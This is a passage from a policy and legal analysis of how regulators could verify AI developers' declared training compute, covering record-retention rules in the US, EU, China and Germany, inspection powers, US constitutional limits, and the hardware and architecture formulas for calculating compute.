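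Some companies must also report to the bureau. Certain US-headquartered recipients must do so monthly if they receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) adds that a company must report its use of the exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users. The records used for these enquiries and reports probably fall under the five-year retention period in part 762, since they concern transactions subject to the export regulations.

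The same rule removed some older duties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule abolished two licence exceptions, AIA and LPP, and a programme for approved data centres. In June 2026, part 762 still listed both exceptions among the provisions with their own recordkeeping requirements.

The new duties may not last in this form. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that authority. A company challenging the rule in court would probably use that support against the bureau.

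### What developers must keep in the EU and New York

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require the developer, rather than the cloud or chip provider, to document training compute and training time and to keep that documentation up to date.

Article 53 does not say how long developers must keep their documentation. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The open-source exemption applies here too. The Act has a similar ten-year duty for high-risk AI systems, but that does not apply to a general-purpose model as such.

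The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly closes this gap for developers based in the EU. Developers that sign its transparency chapter promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after the model's release. The standard form includes the amount of training compute and how the developer measured or estimated it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

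For the model in the opening case, released in September 2025, the ten-year period would end in September 2035. The documentation would preserve the declared 9 × 10^24 operations and an explanation of the estimate. These provisions do not expressly require the developer to keep the job logs, chip readings or invoices behind the estimate, or require its compute provider to keep any records. In 2030, the AI Office might therefore have the declaration but no records to check it against.

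New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep their safety protocols and test records for as long as a model was in use, plus five years. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's SB 53, which requires a developer that redacts parts of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. New York appears to have adopted the same approach. These documents describe how a developer manages risks and need not include a compute total. Neither state requires compute providers to keep a compute total.

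### Network logs in China and invoices in Europe

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. Network operators include the owners and managers of networks and companies that provide services over them, so the requirement covers cloud companies. The logs record network operation and security incidents. They may show that machines were exchanging data, but the law does not require them to show how heavily the chips were used.

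The law does not specify when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they start when each log entry is made. If the training run in the opening case had taken place in China, the provider could have deleted the last of these logs in January 2026, more than seven months before the AI Office's letter.

Tax law can preserve more useful evidence. EU rules on value-added tax require an invoice to state the extent and nature of the service. Germany requires businesses to keep invoices for eight years from the end of the calendar year, so a provider that issued one in July 2025 would have to keep it until the end of 2033. An invoice gives only an upper limit on the training compute, and it might not state the chip-hours if the provider charged a fixed price for a reserved cluster.

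### Limits from data-protection law

Data-protection law can require a company to delete records that an investigator would like it to keep. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs them for their purpose. The regulation protects living people, so it does not apply to a company's total of chip-hours. Many other compute records do contain personal data:

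- **Identity files** contain the most. Egan and Heim's list includes the dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners.
- **Administrative logs** link actions to user accounts and internet addresses. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that even a changing internet address can be personal data if the company holding it has legal means of identifying the user.
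- **Job-scheduler logs** usually name the employee who started each job.
- **Contracts and invoices** may name contact persons and signatories.

Chip telemetry, power readings and allocation logs normally contain no personal data, unless the provider links them to an individual's account.

A retention duty in EU or national law gives a company a legal basis for keeping personal data. A duty that exists only in US law does not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a provider in Europe would need another justification, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. Without any retention duty, the provider would struggle to justify keeping years of user-level logs just because an authority might one day ask for them.

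The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on this conflict before it drafted the 2024 cloud proposal. Some respondents wanted customer data to be processed in line with the GDPR, while others complained that the GDPR had made it harder for US investigators to get data from internet domain registries. The Bureau answered that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. The rule never took effect, so the Bureau did not have to defend that view in practice.

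In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down as disproportionate an EU directive that made telecoms companies keep connection data on practically all users for between six months and two years. A duty to keep compute totals for a small number of very large customers would affect far fewer people, and most of the data would concern companies.

A provider could reduce the conflict by storing the two kinds of information separately. It could keep monthly chip-hours for each corporate customer for ten years, and delete the names and internet addresses of that customer's staff much earlier. The authority could still check how much computing the customer used, but it could no longer find out who started a job or deleted a log, which it might need to know if it suspected that somebody had falsified the records.

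### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who must keep records | Which records | How long, and from when | Customer's training compute included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules, part 762 (in force) | Parties to exports and other covered transactions | Contracts, correspondence, financial records | 5 years from the export, a known re-export or the end of the transaction, whichever is latest | No |
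| US chip-export rule of January 2026 (in force) | Exporters seeking case-by-case review for China or Macau | Licence file with customer checks and intended remote users | 5 years, under part 762 | No |
| US remote-access rule of November 2026 (in force) | Chip suppliers and some data-centre operators | Customer enquiries, licence files and reports | Probably 5 years, under part 762 | No, but files may show capacity for restricted customers |
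| US cloud proposal of January 2024 (not adopted) | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Identity files and reports on foreign training runs | Identity files: 2 years after the account is closed or last used; reports: no period | An estimate, for foreign customers only |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Operators of very large clusters | Customer checks | 7 years, no stated start | Not expressly |
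| New York RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Developers | Full versions of redacted safety documents | Apparently 5 years, as in California's SB 53 | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers; EU representatives of non-EU developers | Technical documentation | Representatives: 10 years from market release; developers: no stated period | Yes, the developer's own figure |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that sign the transparency chapter | Earlier versions of the documentation | Until 10 years after market release | Yes, the developer's own figure |
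| China's Cybersecurity Law (in force) | Network operators, including clouds | Network logs | At least 6 months, presumably from each entry | No |
| German tax law (in force) | Businesses, including compute providers | Invoices | 8 years from the end of the calendar year | Only chip-hours, if the invoice states them |

None of these rules that are in force expressly requires a compute provider to keep a record of the training compute each customer used. The EU requires the figure from the developer, and tax law may require the provider to keep invoices that list chip-hours. An authority that wants more detailed usage records depends on what the provider chose to keep.

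## Legal powers to inspect provider records

An authority can compel a compute provider to hand over usage records it has kept only under a law that covers that provider. In the EU, the Commission's main powers under the AI Act apply to AI developers. US agencies can demand records from a wider range of companies, but the Constitution and a federal privacy statute limit what they can get.

### The Commission's powers over developers

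Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand that the developer of a general-purpose model provide the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and any additional information the Commission needs to assess the developer's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

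In the opening case, the AI Office could ask for the documentation behind the declared 9 × 10^24 operations, and then for the cloud contract, the invoices and the job-scheduler logs. If the developer had rented chips from two companies but sent invoices from only one, the Commission could fine the developer for an incomplete answer, but only after finding out about the second company.

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, through an online interface or other technical means, including access to source code. The AI Office can do this to assess compliance when the answers to its information requests are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model already classified as having systemic risk. A model declared below 10^25 operations is normally not in that class, so in the opening case the AI Office would have to request information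 first. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Evaluations are better suited to answering safety questions than to checking compute figures. Testers who use a model through an online interface can measure its capabilities, but not the number of operations used to train it. The source code might show how the developer set up the training, but not how long the chips ran. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German news site Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. These will not give it access to a cloud company's logs.

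### Whether these powers reach a cloud company

Both articles apply to the model's developer or its representative in the EU. A cloud company that only rented out the chips is neither, so the Commission probably cannot compel it to supply data. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, so the Commission can send them requests about those models. But a question to Amazon about a customer's chip-hours would not concern Amazon's own compliance.

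The EU created much stronger powers in July 2026, but for a different purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows AI Office staff to enter a company's premises, copy its books and data, question its employees and seal rooms. The AI Office may also order a company to retain all the data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance, which could stop logs from expiring during an investigation.

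The AI Office's inspection powers cover certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. They apply to the companies responsible for the system, and only to premises in the EU. The duty to document training compute concerns the underlying model, so the AI Office probably cannot order an inspection just to check a compute figure. If it found training records while inspecting a developer's chatbot business, it could argue that it may use them, because the regulation allows use of the information for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole.

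As adopted in 2023, the EU's Data Act lets the Commission demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need. But the Commission can't use this power to investigate administrative offences, and a false compute declaration would probably count as one.

The AI Office therefore has to get the records through the developer. It can ask the developer to export billing and usage records from its cloud account, or to authorise the cloud company to send them directly. Direct delivery gives better evidence, because the developer never handles the files. The Act does not expressly require the developer to give that permission, and a cloud company that sent the records without it might breach its contract.

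### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new power within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, since Borak had already reported them.

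Mondaq describes two sets of legally binding requests. One concerned safety and security. According to Nemko Digital, an AI assurance firm, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content. They were asked for that summary and for details of how they comply with EU copyright law.

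None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and that it had questioned Chinese companies, among others. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing. They show that the Commission can question dozens of developers at once, but it is not yet known whether it would use the same power to obtain cloud invoices and logs.

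### Customers' privacy rights in the United States

The US Congress could pass a statute that lets officials inspect a compute provider's records, but the courts could strike it down. In a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu examines the constitutional objections that customers and providers might raise. Her conclusions are predictions based on cases about phones, email and online storage.

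The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A search occurs when officials intrude on something a person expects to keep private, if that expectation is reasonable. Customers who encrypt their data clearly expect privacy. Lu argues that this expectation is also reasonable because encryption works like a lock on a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued the opposite, comparing encryption to writing in a foreign language, which does not by itself create a right to privacy. The courts have not settled the question.

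Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* that the police needed no warrant to record the numbers a suspect dialled, because he had conveyed them to the phone company, which recorded them for its own business. The ruling did not cover the content of the calls. Appeals courts have since treated internet addresses like dialled numbers.

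Lu applies the same distinction to compute. The amount of computing a customer bought, its usage logs and the details of the machines it received are the provider's ordinary business records, so the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect them. Training data and model weights that a customer has encrypted resemble the content of a call, so officials would probably need a warrant to obtain them.

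Customers might also lose protection by agreeing to the provider's terms of service, but courts disagree about this. One federal court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's search of his online folders by accepting its terms. In another case, an appeals court found that an internet company's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. The terms of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud leave customers in control of their data and contain no notice of monitoring for the police, so Lu doubts that accepting them is consent.

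### When a provider becomes a government agent

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a private company may search its own systems without a warrant. The company loses this freedom if it searches mainly to help the government, because courts then treat it as a government agent. To decide whether a company is a government agent, some appeals courts ask whether officials knew of the search and whether the company meant to assist them, while others ask whether the government compelled the search.

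US law requires online companies to report child abuse images they find, but it does not require them to search. An appeals court held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it voluntarily scanned files, even though it had to report any such images it found.

On this reasoning, a provider is not acting as a government agent when it counts chip-hours for billing and passes on the total, but it probably is when it begins reading customers' training data because a new law requires it. Lu adds that providers do not publicly claim to monitor the details of customers' training, so it would be hard for them to argue that they had started doing so for business reasons.

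If a provider's software automatically flags a training run as suspicious and officials open the underlying files before any employee has looked at the run, the officials may learn more than the provider did. Some appeals courts would require a warrant for that.

### The First Amendment and compelled reports

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak. Courts are lenient about compelled business disclosures if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and providing it is not unduly burdensome. Lu expects that a duty to report how much compute a customer used would pass this test. A duty to report whether the customer's model could help criminals might face much stricter review, because it would require a judgement that the provider may be unable to make with any certainty.

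A compute total can involve judgement, because the provider must assume a utilisation rate and decide which jobs were training. On Lu's reasoning, a law would be easier to defend if it required providers to report chip-hours and left the authority to convert them into compute.

Lu's strongest objection concerns encrypted data. Several courts have treated computer code as speech, so a law forcing a provider to write software to break its own encryption might compel it to express something it opposes. Apple raised this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock an iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts could decide. An order to export existing billing records would not require a provider to write such software.

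### Carpenter, Patel and the federal privacy statute

The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records without a warrant. The Court held that they needed one, even though the records belonged to the phone companies, because such records give an intimate picture of a person's life and phones generate them automatically. Lu uses the decision to argue that courts will protect content stored in the cloud.

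*Carpenter* gives compute totals little protection. A company's monthly chip-hours reveal its business plans but little about anyone's private life, and a developer that rents 10,000 chips does so deliberately. The Court also said that subpoenas would still suffice in the overwhelming majority of investigations. The argument for a warrant would be stronger if the government demanded administrative logs showing when and from where each employee logged in.

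*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), which Lu does not discuss, may matter more for how an inspection law has to work. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to the police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they had to comply. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the registers.

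*Patel* protected the business holding the records, so a cloud company could object to a surprise inspection of its billing system even if its customers had no privacy right in the data. Congress could meet this objection by letting officials issue subpoenas that the company can contest in court before it hands anything over. The Court does allow surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms sales and mining, but it refused to add hotels to them and would probably refuse to add cloud computing.

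Ordinary legislation is also an obstacle. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies offering computer storage or processing to the public may tell US authorities about their customers, and it probably covers most chip rental. With an administrative subpoena, an agency can obtain a customer's name, address, length and type of service, session times and means of payment. For more detailed usage records, it generally needs the customer's consent, or a court order or warrant, which are tools of criminal investigations. It is unclear whether a subpoena is enough to obtain chip-hours and job logs, so a federal law on compute inspections should expressly cover them. A state law could not override the federal restriction.

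### What export-control officials can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security can already ask a company in the United States to produce the records that its regulations require the company to keep, for inspection and copying. If the company refuses, the bureau can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. This gives the company the kind of review that *Patel* requires. Companies abroad that must keep these records also have to produce them on request.

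In the opening case, the bureau could therefore obtain the chip maker's export file for the 10,000 H100s, but it would have no comparable power over the cloud company's records of an ordinary European customer. It could inspect more for customers headquartered in China or another restricted country under the November 2026 rule on remote access, if that rule survives the dispute over the bureau's authority.

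The bureau also visits foreign sites to check whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Its officers need the host government's cooperation. If a government blocks the checks, the bureau can place the companies concerned on a list that makes further exports to them harder, which gives data-centre operators a strong reason to let inspectors in. However, the visits are meant to check where the chips are and who uses them. The EU's AI Office has no right to see what the bureau finds.

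### Records in another country

The AI Act applies to developers who place models on the EU market, wherever they are established (Article 2, amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A California developer that does so must therefore answer the Commission's questions, even if all its records are in the United States. Collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe would be harder, although the Commission could restrict its model's access to the EU market.

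The cloud company's records are harder to inspect. If the developer in the opening case rented its chips from a US company with a data centre in Virginia, the Commission could not send inspectors there. Treaties on legal assistance may not help either, because they mainly serve criminal investigations and a check on a compute declaration is administrative.

The cloud company could still give the Commission usage totals voluntarily, although its contract with the customer might forbid this. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customer records to US authorities but does not apply the same restriction to foreign ones. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent in writing, which also lifts the Act's restriction on disclosure to US authorities.

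Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US investigators with a valid order under the Stored Communications Act can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce records it controls, even if it stores them in the EU. But the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders, and the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU law. A provider may have to break one side's law or ask a court to resolve the conflict.

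Such checks are even harder in China, where the Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If a training run took place in a Chinese data centre, the Commission would have to rely on what the developer was willing and allowed to send.

### Auditors under Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers, but it does not appear to give auditors a right to demand records from the cloud companies that rented chips to those developers. An auditor can check the cloud invoices a developer produces, but has to trust that the developer has produced all of them.

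Financial auditors ask a client's bank, with the client's permission, to confirm the account balance to them directly. A developer could similarly authorise its compute providers to confirm its chip-hours to an auditor. This would prevent the developer from altering invoices before the auditor sees them, but the auditor would still not know to ask a provider that the developer had not mentioned.

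### Trade secrets

Developers and cloud companies can object that inspections expose trade secrets. Code, training data and model weights are valuable to competitors. Even a total of chip-hours may reveal how large a developer's next model is and when to expect it. An invoice also shows the price the developer negotiated. Heim and colleagues write that oversight could also make it harder for US cloud companies to sell abroad, particularly to foreign governments.

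One answer to concerns about confidentiality is that providers can measure how much compute a customer used, and probably tell whether it went into training, without opening the customer's files. The AI Act also requires the European Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, and the Commission has developers submit their notifications through EU SEND, a platform designed to keep them confidential. These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak, but a central collection of developers' training records would be attractive to hackers and foreign intelligence services.

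Whether totals are enough depends on how close the declared figure is to the threshold. If the invoices in the opening case showed only 2 million chip-hours, the chips would have performed about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on the Commission's assumptions, and 7.1 × 10^24 even if they ran at the full peak speed it assumes. The AI Office could then accept, without seeing any code, that these chips had not crossed the threshold. If the invoices showed the 7.2 million chip-hours of a 30-day reservation, the total would not be enough, and the developer would have to disclose which jobs were training.

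An authority could therefore ask for totals first and request job logs only when the totals don't rule out a breach. It could have a few officials or appointed experts read the logs at the developer's offices, with the names of unrelated projects removed, and take away only the figures they need. Lu accepts that limiting what regulators see makes oversight less useful. If a developer declares compute 10 per cent below the threshold, the authority will probably have to inspect some confidential records.

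## Calculating training compute from stored records

Once an authority has the records, it still has to calculate the number of operations from them. The European Commission's *Annex* (2025), part of the guidelines for general-purpose models, gives a formula for each of two methods. The hardware method starts from the chips and how long they ran, while the architecture method starts from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed.

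### The hardware method

Training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × active seconds

Three of the four inputs are fairly easy to establish. The number and type of chips are in the contract, their peak speed is in the maker's data sheet, and the active time is in the logs. Utilisation is harder to establish because it depends on how well the developer's software kept the chips supplied with work, and invoices don't record it.

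Suppose the developer in the opening case trained on all 10,000 of its H100s for the full 30 days of its reservation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at full speed the cluster would have performed about 2.56 × 10^25 operations. The actual total depends on the utilisation:

| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? |
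|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^24 | No |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.54 × 10^25 | Yes |

The chips and dates are the same in every row, so whether the model crossed the threshold depends only on the utilisation estimate. The declared 9 × 10^24 corresponds to a utilisation of about 35 per cent, and the threshold to 39 per cent. According to Erben and colleagues, language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips wait for data to move through their memory and for earlier calculations to finish. An authority that knows only the chips and the dates therefore cannot rule out any row of the table.

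The Commission's own examples rely on assumed utilisation. For one unnamed language model, it took 370,000 H100-hours from the published description, assumed 50 per cent utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At 30 per cent, the result would have been about 4 × 10^23. Both figures are well above 10^23, the threshold the Commission was illustrating, so the assumption did not affect whether the model exceeded it, but it would matter a great deal in the opening case.

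If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method is to calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. For example, if a developer used 10,000 chips for 20 days and 5,000 for the last ten, an investigator who assumed 10,000 throughout would overstate the total by 20 per cent, twice the margin in the opening case.

Very large clusters also produce unwieldy logs. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips taking part, the average utilisation and the total running time instead of a log for every chip. In a close case, an authority would also want to see how the developer calculated those averages.

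### The architecture method

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. The formula applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For each token, making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more.

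If the model in the opening case had 100 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9 × 10^24 operations. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the total past the threshold.

An investigator can count the parameters in the stored model. The number of training tokens is harder to establish, because a developer can train on the same data many times. In one of the Commission's examples, the dataset had 61 billion tokens, but the developer trained on it 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. The investigator therefore needs the training log as well as the size of the dataset. The log normally records how many steps the run took and how many tokens each step contained.

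The formula needs adjusting for some models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, entering the full number would overstate the compute fourfold. Parameters that the developer keeps fixed during later training need about four operations per token instead of six.

Long texts add operations that the formula leaves out, because the model has to relate each token to more of the others. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, and consider the difference of about 6 per cent small. In the opening case, the same correction would raise 9 × 10^24 to about 9.6 × 10^24, closing more than half the gap to the threshold.

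### Using each method to check the other

Dividing the architecture estimate by the cluster's output at full speed gives the utilisation the chips must have achieved. In the opening case this is 35 per cent, which is unremarkable. If the developer had declared 4 × 10^24 for the same chips and dates, the implied utilisation would be 16 per cent. This could mean that the training was inefficient, that the chips spent much of the month on other work, or that the declaration was too low.

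An implausibly high utilisation figure is also useful. Suppose the developer declares 9 × 10^24 operations but produces invoices for only 3 million chip-hours. The chips would have needed 84 per cent utilisation, far above the usual range. Either the chips used a faster number format than the investigator assumed, or the developer rented more chips from another provider and has not produced those invoices.

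If the two estimates disagree, Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Joint Research Centre, suggest that the authority ask for the inputs to each formula and a more detailed justification. The authority could make a third estimate by inferring chip-hours from the energy used in training, which developers must document under the AI Act. For spot checks, the study suggests estimating compute from a model's benchmark results, since performance tends to improve with compute. This could identify a model that performs far better than expected for its declared compute, but individual benchmark scores vary too much to settle a difference of 10 per cent.

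According to the study, the hardware method suits regulation better because the calculation is simple, works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. But it cannot attribute operations to a particular technique or separate two programs that share a chip. The architecture method can make these distinctions, but it depends on details that only the developer knows.

The study's other way of verifying a declared amount is to compare it with data from the cloud company. The authority could apply the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation, or get a more precise figure from records of activity, such as data traffic between chips and between machines. Combining several kinds of measurement would tighten the upper bound these data give. Because the Commission's power to demand such data is doubtful, the study suggests encouraging developers to obtain the data from their cloud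 companies and submit them as proof of compliance. A developer that knows its declared figure is correct and just below the threshold would have good reason to do this.

### What the EU counts as training compute

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. To decide whether a model has crossed the 10^25 threshold, the developer must estimate the model's cumulative compute, the broad total described earlier. For other purposes, if the model is outside the systemic-risk class, training compute covers only compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters.

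A developer could therefore have two correct totals for the same model. In the opening case, the 9 × 10^24 in the technical documentation might count only the operations used to update the parameters. If the developer had spent another 1.5 × 10^24 operations generating private training data, the cumulative total would be 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, although the documented figure was accurate. The AI Office should ask which definition the developer used before it checks the number for errors.

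The European Commission lists what developers should include in the cumulative total and what they may leave out, and says the exclusions may change as the technology develops.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning that change the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
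| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and other diagnostic work | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn | No |
| Training a parent model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers | No |
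| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Erben and colleagues would count some compute differently from the Commission. They recommend leaving out compute used to generate general synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced them. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10^25, while the Commission's wording suggests adding all ten, giving 10^26.

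Including older parameters also means that a check may need older records. If the developer in the opening case had started from a model it had trained two years earlier, that earlier training would count, but the cloud company might have deleted the usage logs for it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the limit would be 3 × 10^24. The authority needs reliable compute totals from both companies to check whether a modification exceeded the limit.

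### Why a correct calculation can give the wrong total

Recomputation can make chip records show more operations than the developer has to declare. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again when needed. If a developer repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. In the opening case, the chips would perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations, although the developer could correctly declare 9 × 10^24.

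Whether the hardware formula includes this recomputation depends on which measure of utilisation it uses. Model FLOP utilisation, which Erben and colleagues use, is based on tokens processed per second and so leaves recomputation out, while counters inside the chip include it. The same run could therefore show 35 per cent on the first measure and 47 per cent on the second. An investigator who put the higher figure into the formula would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

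Number formats can cause an even larger error. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the European Commission counts operations in all formats equally. Suppose the developer used 8-bit numbers for the full 30 days and reported a utilisation of 30 per cent, meaning 30 per cent of the 8-bit peak. The total would be 1.54 × 10^25 operations. An investigator who used the 16-bit peak would calculate 7.7 × 10^24 and wrongly accept the declaration. Readings that list activity by format, such as those from NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, would reveal the mistake.

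When programs using different number formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues advise calculating with the chips' peak speed for the smallest format, though they accept that this may overestimate the total. An authority can reasonably use this method to decide which developers to question, but it should not accuse a developer based on a deliberately high estimate.

Idle time on reserved chips can also explain the whole gap. If a run would have reached exactly 10^25 operations in 30 days, three idle days would reduce its total to 9 × 10^24 without changing the invoice.

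Ordinary hardware failures have less effect. After a failure, the developer restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps it lost. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation during Llama 3's training by only about 1 per cent.

An abandoned run can be much larger. Suppose the developer trained for five days, found a fault in the data and started a new run. Five days at the average rate in the opening case is 1.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the gap between the declaration and the threshold. This compute probably does not count if the developer discarded the parameters, but it does if the final run started from them. The chip records would show training in either case, so an investigator needs the saved copies of the model or a log showing where the final run began. Smaller experiments raise the same problem, and a developer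 may run hundreds of them.

### Telling training from other uses

Workload classification means inferring from usage data whether chips were training a model, running one or doing something else. It reduces how much computing an investigator has to ask the developer to explain.

The simplest indicator that Erben and colleagues describe is the hardware a customer used. A customer that had tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model. More precise methods use readings from the whole cluster or from individual machines. Engineers can write rules for interpreting these readings or train a machine-learning program to recognise patterns in them. In large training runs, groups of chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. Chips used to answer users' questions exchange less, and their activity rises and falls with demand.

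Erben and colleagues consider the approach technically feasible, but they don't report measured accuracy for any of these methods. Before relying on a classifier, an authority would need to know how often it misclassifies jobs. The authority could test it on jobs whose purpose the developer had already proved by other means.

Accuracy could also fall if a developer tried to disguise its training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect it to be difficult to classify chip activity from power consumption and similar outside measurements when a government with large resources might be trying to cheat on an agreement with other countries. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then match readings to programs they had seen. A company has fewer resources than a government, but it could still change its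 software to make training look less regular.

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from running models could not determine which compute counts under EU rules. The Commission counts generating private synthetic data, which looks much like answering users' questions because both involve running a model. It usually does not count experiments, although they look like training. The classifier would put both in the wrong group, so the authority would still need job records or training code to correct the total.

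Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could rule out a prohibited run without classifying all its workloads. It accounts for as many chip-hours as it can, then shows that too few remain for such a run. In the opening case, the developer might prove that 2.16 million of its 7.2 million chip-hours went to safety evaluations. The remaining 5.04 million would reach 10^25 operations only at a utilisation above 56 per cent. If chip readings showed 50 per cent, the developer would have shown that these chips did not cross the threshold, without revealing what most of the remaining jobs did.

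Inspectors could check some declared jobs by rerunning parts of them. Scher and Thiergart think this would require a data centre that both sides trust with the code and data, which they call "a tall order" between countries. It might be easier between a regulator and a company, if the company had kept everything needed to repeat the work.

### The proposed compute provisioning audit

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how cloud companies could carry out the hardware calculation for their customers. The paper proposes a compute provisioning audit for US export control. This audit would be useful if the Bureau of Industry and Security let foreign cloud companies buy US chips only on condition that they capped the number of operations they supplied to particular customers.

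The cloud company would first link its allocation logs and its billing or usage records to each customer's identifier, and add any utilisation or power readings it had. It would then apply the hardware formula to each job. If it had not measured utilisation, it could multiply billed chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and a default utilisation, or estimate the operations from power use.

The company would then add up the chip-hours for each customer's jobs and compare the total with the chip-hours it had billed. If the jobs in the opening case accounted for 5.04 million chip-hours and the invoice showed 7.2 million, the company would have to find out whether the other 2.16 million were idle time or jobs missing from its records. Twice a year, it would report each customer's total to the bureau or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records. A run that spanned two reporting periods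 would appear in both reports.

The proposal assumes that the cloud company can see individual jobs, but customers often run their own schedulers, and the company may know only which machines they rented. It would then have to use billed hours and the default utilisation. For the 30-day reservation, the choice of default would in effect decide the result, because 40 per cent would put the customer above 10^25 operations and 35 per cent would put it below.

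The total also includes all of the customer's computing, not just the training of one model. It is suitable for enforcing a limit on how much computing a customer may receive, but to check an EU declaration, the authority would have to subtract the compute used for evaluations, experiments and work on other models.

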